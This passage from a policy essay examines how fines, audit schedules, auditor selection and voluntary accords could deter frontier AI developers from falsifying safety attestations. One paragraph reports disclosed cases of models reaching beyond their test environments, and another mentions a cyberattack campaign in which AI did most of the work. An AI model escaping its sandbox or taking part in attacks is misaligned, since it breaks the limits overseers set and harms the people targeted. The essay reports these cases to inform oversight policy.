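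SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Such a contract could therefore exempt a developer from some of the law's duties.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so of the three states, only California could fine a developer under its law in 2026. The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers cannot lead to a fine by itself, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties in California. In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can sue for them.

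### What the fines can deter

A developer that loses its gain when caught has no reason to falsify if the detection probability is at least G / (G + R), where G is the gain from falsifying and R is the sanction. The table applies this rule to three statutory maximum fines, assuming the fine is the only sanction. The European figure is for a developer with $20 billion in turnover.

| Maximum fine | Probability needed for a $1 million gain | For a $40 million gain | For a $400 million gain |
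|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 50% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, later violation) | 25% | 93% | 99.3% |
| $600 million (EU) | 0.2% | 6.3% | 40% |

The state fines might deter a developer from falsifying a minor report to save some staff time. They are far too small to deter the fictional developer's $40 million lie, because a check of 100 records exposes it only 65% of the time. If the developer keeps its gain after being caught, the fines would not deter the lie even if detection were certain.

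Legislators had considered larger fines. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original maximums were also ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. With a $30 million fine, the required probability for a $40 million gain would have been 57%, so checking 100 records behind every attestation would have deterred a repeat offender, but it does not with a $3 million fine.

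The fines apply per violation, so a court could increase the total by counting one forgery several times, for example once for each document that repeats it. If 100 records were checked for every attestation, California would have to establish 22 violations to deter the fictional developer, and New York would have to establish eight. Relying on this would be unwise, because the amounts are maximums and depend on the severity of each violation.

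SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for doing so apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained a large enough model could break this rule without risking the penalty, even though it may be especially tempted to lie if it expects to fail without a successful release.

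European fines are large enough to matter, but the maximum depends on the developer's turnover. With a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum is $30 million and the required probability is 57%. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum. If it fined the company with a $20 billion turnover a tenth of the maximum, the required probability would rise from 6.3% to 40%.

A developer caught lying may lose customers, investors and government contracts in addition to being fined. If a verifier checks one attestation in ten, the total loss has to be about $573 million to deter the fictional developer. California's fine would be less than 0.2% of that. The state laws probably deter large falsifications mainly by making them public and illegal, so how well they deter depends on how customers and investors react.

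### How often to audit

Brundage and colleagues base how often something is audited on how quickly it changes. They suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for what changes slowly, such as governance, safety culture and the company's procedure for approving releases. Training runs, new releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review of whether the safeguards worked and the company's decisions were sound. Software would continuously monitor whatever can change from one day to the next, such as a model's settings and its answers to users, and alert the auditors when something no longer matches what they certified.

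Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditors had reviewed the change. For example, if an auditor certified a filter in March and the developer moved the model to a new platform in May, the certificate would stop covering the model in May, although the next yearly review might be ten months away. Customers would know that the old conclusion no longer applied before anyone knew whether the filter worked on the new platform.

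It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this, including on how much a model's capabilities must grow before it needs another audit. Customers would learn to ignore suspensions if every small update suspended a certificate, but a developer could avoid a rule that covered only large updates by splitting a large update into smaller ones.

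Scheduling checks by rate of change works well for outdated attestations, but it doesn't account for how much a developer would gain by lying. Governance may change slowly, yet a false statement about who approved a dangerous release could be worth millions. The verifier therefore needs a separate calculation for falsification and should use whichever schedule requires more checks. If the fictional developer saves $40 million a year by turning off a filter, a $3 million fine would require about 20 random checks a year. A yearly check would be enough only with a sanction of at least $61 million.

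Auditors may also have a much lower chance of finding a forgery than the 65% in these examples. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the company is not deceiving them. If an annual audit of this kind had a 10% chance of exposing the fictional developer's forgery, the sanction would have to be $360 million to deter it. The third level, which would detect most concealment, might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and governments invest enough.

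Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the second level might cost $1 million or more. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so a developer that cared only about cost might skip its first audit and risk the fine. The fine for later violations gives such a developer a stronger reason to comply.

Companies can also audit themselves between outside checks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how often an internal team that reports to the board should do this. The Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for telling the board whether their risk management is adequate. In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two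 to three years.

Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for governance but too slow for models. Major releases have come about every 110 days, so an internal team that audits once a year would face about three new releases between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each can take weeks of interviews and paperwork, and safety staff would have to spend time answering auditors. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and the period after a serious incident. For a sudden problem, they suggest a rapid review, which gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

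Even a rapid review that starts on release day would take 38% to 51% of the time until the next release. For a claim about a particular model, it would be better to check before release or monitor continuously. Gomez and colleagues recommend continuous auditing to complement periodic audits, although it requires a large initial investment and someone to check the automated tools.

The audit plan also needs updating. Professional standards for internal auditors require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and their guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Gomez and colleagues give an example. In August 2025, Anthropic described people as closely directing the cyberattacks that used its models, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have underestimated that risk.

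Internal audits could expose an employee who forges test results to meet a deadline. They are a weaker safeguard if senior managers want the forgery, because those managers may influence the audit team's budget and careers. A company should therefore not count internal audits towards the outside checks it needs.

### Who chooses the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. The pollution audits in Gujarat showed how badly this arrangement can work, and several current proposals for AI have the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes plans under which governments would license private organisations to audit or certify developers, but developers would typically select and pay these organisations.

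The most ambitious of these is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary certification and protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

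Legal protection makes certification more valuable, so the risk of losing certification could deter falsification. But the protection could also weaken deterrence by reducing what a developer would owe if its false claim led to harm. Lawmakers could avoid this by withdrawing the protection from any developer that obtained its certificate with false records.

Supporters of private verifiers plausibly argue that these verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency would, and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. But if their clients are developers, verifiers can compete for business by being lenient as well as by being good at finding problems.

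AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, since an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. This incentive is better but limited. An insurer pays only up to the policy's maximum, so one with a $500 million limit has little financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $50 billion one. Insurers can also often refuse to pay customers who lied to them, which would punish a dishonest developer but also reduce the insurer's need to expose the lie in advance.

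Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

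Established audit firms would benefit from rules that require accreditation and exclude cheaper rivals. That interest is a reason for caution about accreditation as the remedy, though it does not affect Desai's observation about the gaps in the Accord. An accredited auditor still has to please the developer if the developer can switch to another accredited auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues also include people from organisations that evaluate, insure or certify AI systems, but they argue that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems elsewhere. They wanted progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026.

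Auditor independence is difficult even with good rules because there are so few leading developers. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the Accord would exceed both limits, since even with equal fees each company would provide about 17%.

New York's proposed bill is a partial compromise. Until 2029, developers could choose any auditor without financial ties to them, and after that they could choose only auditors accredited by the state. They could never make payment depend on the findings, and the state could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To use that power well, officials would have to repeat some audits themselves, as engineers did in Gujarat, but the bill does not require this.

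### The case for voluntary commitments

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. One advantage is speed, since the Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois will not require audits until almost 18 months after the governor signed its law. Voluntary standards are also easier to change when a method proves useless. The Accord allows for governments later turning its measures into law.

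Companies may also promise to report more than a legislature requires. According to the California committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 53 would therefore probably not have required Anthropic to report the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. If each disclosure risked a large fine, companies might search less hard for these cases.

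These advantages are greatest for honest mistakes and for methods that are still changing. They do little to deter a company that has decided to lie, because the Accord has no penalties and a signatory can leave. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Mascellino, and said AI companies should police themselves. So the whole $573 million sanction in the earlier example would have to come from other laws and from customers and investors, who can react only if they find out about the lie.

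The signatories could make their promises easier to enforce by publishing the auditor's name, what the audit covers and when it will finish. Outsiders could then see whether an audit was late or had left out an important system. In California, a materially false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk could lead to a fine under SB 53, even if the company made the statement to fulfil a voluntary promise.
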